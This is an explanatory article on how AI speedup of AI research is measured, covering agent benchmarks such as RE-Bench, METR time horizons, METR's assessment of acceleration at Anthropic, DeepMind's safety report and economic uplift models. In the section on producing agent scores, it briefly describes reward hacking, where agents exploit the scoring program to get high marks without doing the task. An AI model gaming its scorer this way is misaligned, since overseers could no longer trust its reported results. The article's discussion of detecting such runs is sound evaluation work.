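# Autonomous agent scores and the uplift AI gives to working researchers

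## What do an agent's score and a researcher's uplift each measure?

AI companies use their existing models to help build the next ones. The models write code, launch experiments and fix what breaks, and people inside and outside the companies want to know how much this speeds up AI research. Most published measurements come from tests in which an AI agent does a research task alone and a program scores the result. An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it type commands on a computer, read the output and act again, for hours if needed. In the companies, however, a person and a model do much of the work together, and the benefit is the time the person saves.

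An agent's score and a researcher's uplift are easy to confuse. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in September that OpenAI now had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People use phrases like "a few days" when discussing tests of agents working alone, whereas "under human direction" describes people working with AI. A system could do very well on one measure and only moderately well on the other, and following a single job through both kinds of test is the easiest way to see why.

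### One task, two tests

Suppose a research team has a training script, a program that shows a language model a great deal of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the text better. A standard run takes ten minutes, and the team wants it to take less than five without changing the resulting model.

To test an agent alone, the tester copies the script onto a sealed-off computer and gives the agent a page of instructions to make the script as fast as possible within eight hours without changing the results. The agent reads the code, times its parts, tries changes and submits a new version. A scoring program then runs the new script, compares the trained model with the original and converts the running time into a number. A well-made scoring program gives no credit if the script is fast only because the agent dropped half of the training text. This number is the *autonomous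 score*, the result an AI agent gets on a test task with no human help after the instructions.

We can also give the same script and model to a researcher and time the researcher. The researcher spends twenty minutes explaining to the agent what the script is for and which parts must not be changed, then goes to do something else. Three hours later, the researcher finds that the agent has been improving how the script loads its data, when the real delay is in how the chips exchange results, and spends ten minutes correcting it. After another two hours, the agent has a script that runs in four minutes, and the researcher takes an hour and a half to check it. The job took seven hours in total, but only two hours of the researcher's time. The *task speedup* is the time a task takes without AI divided by the human time it takes with AI. If the same person would have needed eight hours without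 AI, the task speedup is 8 / 2 = 4.

The eight hours is hard to measure because nobody can watch the same researcher do the same job for the first time twice. The figure has to come from the researcher's own guess or from a comparison with people who worked without AI, as in an experiment that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran on a fixed set of tasks. An agent, however, can start from scratch as often as the tester likes. This difference is a large part of why there are many autonomous scores but few good measurements of people.

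The ten-minute correction is an *intervention*, a correction or new instruction that a person gives while the agent is working. In *assistance*, the researcher writes most of the code and asks the model for pieces of it, steering throughout. In *delegation*, the researcher sends off the instructions and looks only at the finished script. The story above is delegation with one intervention, and a lot of real work is probably mixed in this way. A test of an agent alone is a test of pure delegation, with a program checking the result at the end.

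### Four numbers for one model

*Uplift* is how much more a person achieves, or how much faster they work, with AI than without it. The baseline can also be an older model, and a researcher who already had last year's model gains less from this year's than one who had nothing. Task speedup is uplift on one task. Two wider quantities also matter for the pace of AI progress, and the training script can illustrate all of them with invented figures.

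Suppose the tester runs the agent alone ten times. In three runs it gets the script under five minutes, and in the other seven it keeps optimizing the data loading until time runs out, so its autonomous score is 30%. The same model gave the researcher a task speedup of 4 because the researcher pointed out the real cause of the delay.

But the researcher does not spend the whole week making scripts faster. Say that jobs of this kind take up ten hours out of forty, and that the other thirty go to choosing what to try, reading results and talking to colleagues, where the model is no help. Work that used to fill forty hours now takes 30 + 10/4 = 32.5, and

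$$\frac{40}{32.5} \approx 1.23.$$

The *researcher uplift* is the factor by which all of a researcher's activities would have to speed up to match the effect of AI. For example, if AI makes a quarter of the researcher's weekly work four times as fast, the effect is the same as speeding up everything by 23%, so the uplift is 1.23.

*Research acceleration* is the factor by which AI progress as a whole speeds up. Progress also depends on computing power, because experiments must queue for chips no matter how quickly people write them. If we crudely assume that half the time between advances is spent waiting for chips, the uplift of 1.23 gives an acceleration of about 1.10.

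So one model has a score of 30%, a task speedup of 4, a researcher uplift of 1.23 and a research acceleration of 1.10. These four numbers don't have to move together. Suppose a better model finds the real delay by itself nine times out of ten. The autonomous score triples, but the researcher saves only the ten minutes of correction and still spends an hour and a half checking, so the task speedup rises only to 4.4 and the researcher uplift to 1.24. With other made-up figures, a small rise in the score could raise uplift a lot, for instance if it made the checking unnecessary.

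At least one company's safety policy, Anthropic's, sets a threshold for research acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes two conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI, rather than growth in computing power, must be a plausible cause. Neither a high autonomous score nor a large task speedup would meet that threshold by itself.

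Companies also publish counts of activity, which are separate from the four quantities. OpenAI's November sequel to its September post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, sorts its evidence into inputs (such as how much OpenAI's staff use agents), process, and outputs, which include lines of code changed and experiments run. A researcher who runs three times as many experiments may not be learning three times as much, and OpenAI wrote in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such metrics because research has many possible bottlenecks.

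### How a test of an agent alone is built

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench in 2024, and it became the model for later tests of this kind. It has seven environments, each a self-contained machine learning problem with a computer, starting code and a scoring program. Each is meant to take a human expert about eight hours. In one, which is very close to the job described above, the contestant must make a script for fine-tuning a language model run faster without changing what the script does.

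RE-Bench stood out for comparing agents with human experts. Wijk and colleagues had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts in the same environments as the agents, with the same scoring. The best agents of the day outscored people when both had two hours, but people did better with longer time budgets. Agents made most of their gains early, whereas people kept improving as they came to understand the problem. Today's agents are far stronger, so the ranking is of historical interest. The result still shows that an autonomous score always applies to a particular time budget, and that whether agents or people are better at a task may have no answer until that budget is specified.

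*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a drawback of this design. Each task needs a clear criterion of success so that a program can mark it, and the instructions must contain everything necessary so that the comparison with people is fair. Test tasks therefore need much less context than a typical task in the middle of a larger project. Context here means what experienced employees know that appears in no task description, such as which bugs a package has had before or whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch to a thorough fix.

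Kwa and colleagues also tested how much familiarity with the code affects completion time, using a small set of real problems from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. Test designers time outsiders, but a task speedup depends on how long the researcher would take without AI, and the researcher with the slow training script is usually its maintainer.

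Producing an agent's score also takes a lot of work. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, staff first adjust the agent's software on a separate set of practice tasks. They then run the agent six independent times on every test task, for roughly a thousand runs in all. Programs and people search the runs for reward hacking, where the agent gets a high mark by exploiting the scorer without doing the job, and reviewers rescore the cases they confirm. The process usually takes one to two weeks or longer.

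### Time horizons

Scores from different benchmarks do not combine in any obvious way. A model might cut a script's running time by 60% and fix 40% of a list of bugs, but those percentages measure different things. Kwa and colleagues proposed using the time a task takes a human as a common unit.

They put together 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people anything from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven were the RE-Bench environments. The other 66 were single steps lasting between one second and thirty, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and agents attempted them too. For each model the researchers then fitted a curve that gives its chance of success on a task from the human time *t*:

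$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% *time horizon*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes. Horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

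An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate at which it is stated. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet means about ten minutes. If the formula is taken literally, a fivefold gap implies *β* ≈ 0.86, and the same curve puts the 99% horizon at around fifteen seconds, some 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. That last figure is not reliable. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the estimate. But the figure does give an idea of how much shorter tasks would have to be for an agent to go from succeeding half the time to needing no checking.

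An agent's two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR notes that it is often misread as the time the agent spends working, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It is also often misread as an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone deciding which tasks to hand over would find it much more useful to know which third a task belongs to than to know the horizon.

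The human times are averages over successful attempts only, and on the longer tasks in the 2025 study just 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to include the uncertainty in human times. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the growth rate looks much more trustworthy than any individual horizon. But the growth rate could also be off if METR had stronger people attempting the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

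A steady slope does not necessarily mean steady progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how difficulty for an AI varies with human time, without assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

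### Where scores stood in November 2026

By early 2026 METR's task suite was becoming too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as close to saturation. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the problem most plainly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its estimated 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimating where the fitted curve crosses 50% requires failures as well as successes, so when a model solves nearly everything, the long tasks do little to constrain the estimate. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

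On November 20 came a larger revision, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The second half of their title is "and are getting harder to measure". They added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. The trend held up. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results: recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among them, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At the old pace of seven months, horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year. At 3.6 months they grow tenfold. (Some news reports give the original chart a doubling time of four months, but the headline figure in the 2025 paper was seven.)

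The update also tried tasks that require judgement and can't be marked by a program, and the results on these were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who graded the designs found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". Coarse grades from a few experts are weak evidence for a trend, and Matt Putz, one of METR's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

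Part of the difficulty is the expert time required. RE-Bench had about ten human attempts of eight hours each for every environment. Timing week-long tasks as thoroughly would take around 400 expert hours per task, so six such tasks would take about as long as the 2,529 hours of human attempts in the 2025 study. As Cotra points out, the human times for the longest tasks are therefore more often guesses, which makes the measurement less precise for the best models. The other difficulty is that the work researchers still do better than models, such as choosing what to look into next, is largely hard to score automatically. Laboratories have improved their models fastest where a program can check the answer, because reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) is easiest to apply there. Tests that rely on the same kind of checking will tend to show the models at their best.

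None of this shows whether an autonomous score overstates or understates uplift. The same model's score might overstate it on some tasks and understate it on others.

Scores may overstate uplift. A model that finishes week-long test tasks might save a researcher very little time if the researcher's tasks are vaguer, depend on context the model lacks, or need enough checking to cancel the time saved. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons mislead about real research in this way. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, estimates derived from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its internal work.

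Scores may also *understate* uplift. In a test, an agent that makes one mistake and never recovers gets no credit for its other abilities. With a researcher to catch the mistake in ten minutes, the same agent saved six hours on the training script. If people can still, with little effort, supply the judgement that METR found lacking in November, AI could be speeding up research a great deal even while it scores poorly at doing research alone.

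## How much is AI speeding up research inside the labs?

Two assessments of whether AI has sped up progress inside AI companies came out in October and November 2026, and their results seem to conflict. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind assessed its own progress and found no significant speedup. AI writes most of the code at both companies, so the amount of AI-written code probably doesn't explain the difference.

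### Evidence from Anthropic before November

Before METR's visit, the public evidence about Anthropic was mostly code counts and staff impressions. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that a typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

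Staff impressions also have problems. In the spring, Anthropic reported that its staff put the productivity gain from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that, taken literally, this would be a researcher uplift of 4, as if meetings and thinking went four times as fast along with the coding, and calls this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

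A better approach is to measure how quickly successive models improve, rather than relying on staff. If AI is speeding up research, that rate should increase.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI usage and the computing power used to train models. METR described the access as unprecedented, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The team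 therefore relied heavily on scores supplied by Anthropic for the newest models.

METR had little financial reason to please Anthropic, its host. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic's interests were mixed. It was about to sell shares to the public, which rapid progress would help, but its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down.

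The yardstick was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original index to put models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. It assumes that each model *m* has a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*, and looks for the values that best fit

$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

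where *α* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The curve has nearly the same form as the one behind METR's time horizons. The difference is that difficulty comes out of the fit itself instead of from people working against the clock.

Points on such a scale have no natural unit, so a model with twice as many points is not twice as good, but we can compare how fast models gain points. METR found that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

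### How firm is the factor of two?

This confidence interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the noise in the scores. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

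The result depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with a recent smaller model, to about 1.9. The distinction matters because a jump might happen only once, whereas a steeper slope means that the next year will also be fast. There are only a handful of models after the bend, so one or two more can determine which explanation fits better.

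Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capability, in which case part of the later rise is an artefact and the Anthropic-only estimate of 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are a poor guide to real capability and the 1.9 estimate is more trustworthy. The published figures don't settle which reason is right.

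AI may not account for all of the acceleration, because hiring, better training data or one very good idea could also make a company's models improve faster for a year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. On the central estimates, Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old value and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old value (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). If the pace rose to 1.4 times its old value instead, the same share gives about 1.3.

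The 80% is the least reliable of these numbers. METR itself calls the judgement substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons behind it.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR said that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and much of what METR found depended on the removed material. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

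The public argument is weaker than the one that persuaded METR, because METR could show the index but gave more weight to other evidence. Readers cannot tell how much weaker it is, and anyone who accepts the factor of two on the basis of more than the index has to trust METR's judgement. For example, METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain about them.

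There is some reason to trust the result. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. People are less likely to read a result into ambiguous evidence when they did not expect it.

Anthropic's private estimate was also close to METR's. The company's public risk report of August said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have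 been more informative to the public than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it attracts attention because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

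Even in public, Anthropic was less confident in its August conclusion than before. Benzinga (2026) reports that this was because the company's most concrete task-based tests were beginning to saturate, so they no longer measured improvements well. METR had the same problem with the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. Saturation is less of a problem for an index that pools many benchmarks, because harder benchmarks can replace the ones models have mastered, but someone still has to keep writing them.

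### DeepMind's report of no significant speedup

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the safety document for a model that Google DeepMind released in October, found no significant "end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own research. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of research and development, so the first finding doesn't rule out that DeepMind's engineers are writing code much faster.

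People's continued involvement is by itself weak evidence that the speedup is small, because they can take part in nearly every job and still spend little time on each. In the earlier example of the slow training script, the agent needed the researcher at several points, but the job took two hours of human time instead of eight.

Some invented figures illustrate the range. Suppose that all code changes at a company used to take equally long, and that 12% now take no human time while people still take part in the other 88%. If people save no time on those, coding as a whole is 1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14 times as fast. If they need half as much time as before, it is 1 / 0.44 ≈ 2.3 times as fast.

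The share of code that AI writes is no better a guide. *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, in The Decoder, reports that the share across Google rose from 25% of new code in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the result. Anthropic's share, at more than 80%, is only slightly higher. The two companies may count differently, and Google's figure covers far more than AI research. Still, the shares are similar, while progress was measured to have doubled at one company and reportedly did not accelerate significantly at the other.

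About six weeks after the Argon report, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on November 29, he described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AI systems now help DeepMind's researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs without people, and said people would keep overseeing it.

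The interview doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can contribute a lot to progress that is no faster than before, if progress would otherwise have slowed as the easy improvements ran out. Kavukcuoglu was also talking partly about release dates. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the launches don't necessarily mean that Google is improving its models faster. A company also has to justify the claims in a safety report to people who might act on them, whereas an executive giving an interview about a successful product has a strong incentive to sound impressive. A new assessment in DeepMind's next safety report would be much better evidence than the interview of whether its pace changed in November.

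### What could reconcile the two findings

The simplest explanation is that both are right and the companies differ. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) quotes a DeepMind employee who worked on model training as saying that Google didn't prioritise agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job by itself, while the company was racing to defend its search business. The Decoder mentions that Google allows some DeepMind staff to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An anonymous remark and a list of permitted tools aren't strong evidence, but weaker coding agents would produce this pattern, in which AI writes plenty of code but research as a whole hardly speeds up.

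Timing could also explain some of the gap, because a recent acceleration barely shows in a yearly average. If a lab's pace had doubled three months before the assessment, its progress over the past year would be (9 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 12 = 1.25 times the old rate, an increase that is easy to miss given the scatter in a few models' scores. At Anthropic, the unreleased models strengthened the case for acceleration, and a lab that looked only at its released models would have seen less evidence of it.

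How much acceleration a company finds also depends on how it measures capability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index and Epoch's public one disagree because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's at the higher end. If models improve at different rates in different subjects, the mix of benchmarks affects how much acceleration an index records. Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely, reasoning that agentic coding matters more for AI's ability to improve AI. That is reasonable if the worry is a feedback loop, but "twice as fast" might not hold for abilities that Anthropic's index covers thinly. METR similarly limited its own claim to well-specified tasks.

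The most confusing difference between these estimates is their baselines. METR compared Anthropic's current pace of research with its past pace, while Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga describes it, compared the current pace with what it would be without AI. AI was already helping somewhat during METR's baseline period, so METR's comparison leaves out some of that help. If AI had made research 10% faster on average in those months, the speedup of 1.7 implied by METR's central figures would become 1.1 × 1.7 ≈ 1.9 relative to a world without AI. Similarly, if "no significant acceleration" at DeepMind means no large change from its recent past, AI could still be doing a lot to keep progress there from slowing down.

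The growth of time horizons shows how easily a choice of baseline can mislead. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months and now finds that they double every 3.6 months, a speedup of about 1.9 times. The match with the 1.9 figure for Anthropic's index is mostly coincidence. The seven-month estimate covers growth since 2019, and Todd notes that horizons had already begun to grow faster after 2024. The speedup would be smaller if it were measured from the same starting period as METR's work at Anthropic.

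There is less sign of acceleration outside the companies. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined public records of algorithmic optimisation, including long-running contests to train a small language model or image classifier as quickly as possible. Language models helped set some of the recent records, but METR found no clear change in the rate of improvement, unlike in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results. METR called this somewhat puzzling. It is especially odd given Anthropic's internal test of making training code run faster, where the result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A possible explanation is that Anthropic's test starts from a fixed piece of slow code with plenty to fix, while years of competition have already removed the easy gains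 from the public records. The contests are also run without Anthropic's strongest unreleased models and most of its computing power, so they may not reflect what happens inside the company.

METR's assessment is the better of the two pieces of evidence because outsiders did the work and could say what was missing. It makes an acceleration at Anthropic likely, most plausibly to between 1.4 and 2 times the earlier pace. AI is probably responsible for a large part of that acceleration, though its share is uncertain. DeepMind's report is a good reason not to apply that range to the whole industry.

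### Assistance or delegation?

None of these measurements shows whether the speedup came from assistance or delegation. A capability index measures the models a company ends up with, so the same 1.9 could come from researchers who use AI for small pieces of everything they do or from researchers who hand over half their experiments. Lorica's summary credits 80% of the acceleration to "AI assistance", but it uses the word in the everyday sense of help of any kind, including delegation.

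Descriptions of how people work don't show how much the AI does on its own either. Anthropic describes an engineer who directs and reviews the code instead of typing it, but that engineer might be correcting the model every few minutes or reviewing finished work at the end of the day. DeepMind's finding that people remain involved could likewise mean that a person writes half of every change or gives one sentence of guidance. To distinguish these cases, a company would have to record how often people step in and how much time they spend when they do. OpenAI has published some internal data of this kind.

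The index doesn't directly measure how much AI helps individual researchers, because progress also depends on computing power. For that reason, Cotra infers that Anthropic's researchers must be getting much more than a twofold uplift.

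## How does faster work on single tasks become faster research?

Cotra infers the uplift to researchers from the pace of their whole company. The calculation can also start from single tasks, where the speedups are often large. METR (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. A few assumptions are enough to convert a task speedup into a researcher uplift and then a research acceleration, though a task speedup of 13 doesn't make anyone's research 13 times as fast.

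### If the mix of work stays the same

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, and each project still needs as much of the other work as before, the researcher can finish at most twice as many projects. In general, if coding takes up a share *β* of the time and AI makes it *g* times as fast, the researcher uplift is

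$$U = \frac{1}{(1-\beta) + \beta/g}.$$

With *β* = 0.5, coding eight times as fast gives an uplift of 1.78, and coding a hundred times as fast gives 1.98. The same formula gave the uplift of 1.23 in the earlier example, where a quarter of the week's work went four times as fast.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports running into it. As its models produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

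But the limit of two holds only if researchers keep the old mix of work, and faster coding gives them a reason to change it. Someone who used to think for a day about which of five experiments to run might now run all five. The extra code then replaces some of the thinking, so output can more than double even though the thinking is no faster.

### Letting code replace other work

Economists describe this kind of trade with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. One of the simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

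$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here *Y* is the value of the research, *q*ₙ is the amount of code, *q*ₒ is the amount of other work, and *β* is again the share of time that went to coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of *M* and the other work stays the same, *Y* rises by a factor of *M* to the power *β*. *Y* has no ceiling, but the returns diminish. With *β* = 0.5, doubling *Y* takes four times as much code.

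The constant-elasticity (CES) function is more general:

$$Y = \left[\beta q_n^{\rho} + (1-\beta) q_o^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The new quantity *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input, such as code, makes up for less of another, such as judgement. At *σ* = 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless, and the limit of two applies again. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. At higher values, the inputs replace each other more easily.

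If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, the uplift from coding *g* times as fast is

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

For *β* = 0.5 and *g* = 8, this gives an uplift of 1.78 at *σ* = 0, 2.83 at *σ* = 1 and 4.5 at *σ* = 2. So even if we measured exactly how much faster people code, their uplift would still be very uncertain unless we also knew *σ*.

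### Eight times as much code

Kwa (July 2026) avoids much of this problem by starting from the amount of code instead of coding speed. Anthropic had reported that the code its engineers merged per person per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and reached eight times its 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. If researchers spend half their time coding, a Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of √8 ≈ 2.83. This figure includes only the help with code, on the assumption that all other work goes at its old speed.

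Other values of *σ* give nearly the same answer:

| Elasticity *σ* | Coding speedup needed for 8× code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* attributes this insensitivity to two effects that nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster move their time to the other work. Producing eight times as much code in the remaining hours then requires an extremely large speedup, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more hours on it, so a smaller speedup is enough to reach the same output, but each bit of speedup adds more uplift.

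The cancellation depends on the number eight. Kwa shows that for small changes in *σ* around 1,

$$\Delta \ln U \approx \beta(1-\beta)\left[-\ln M + \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln M)^2\right](\sigma-1),$$

and the bracket is zero when *M* = *e*² ≈ 7.4. If code output rose to 20 times the old level, the same model would give an uplift of 3.4 at *σ* = 0.5 and 6.0 at *σ* = 2. Anthropic's output per person went from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and then to 8, so it might not stay near the convenient value for long.

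The eightfold rise is also evidence about *σ*. If code could not replace other work at all, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much of it. Kwa thinks *σ* is probably at least 0.5, since a lower value would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast. But this reasoning assumes that people don't write code they don't need. Someone sure that code is a poor substitute for judgement could conclude from the same rise that a lot of the code is wasted.

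The result is much more sensitive to *β*, the share of time that went to coding before AI. Kwa uses 50% because that was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The uplift is 2 if the share was a third, and 1.68 if it was a quarter. The right share also depends on whose code Anthropic is counting. Anthropic's figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it could include people who build products and do no research, and a few very prolific contributors could raise it a lot.

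### Is the extra code worth as much?

So far, the calculation treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to a line from 2024. But AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick plot, more than writing code that controls an expensive training run. Kwa therefore assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if low-stakes code is written 27 times faster, high-stakes code is written 3 times faster. This lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much coding time was low-stakes to begin with.

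AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment with open-source developers, ten of the developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4, and the version with low- and high-stakes code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

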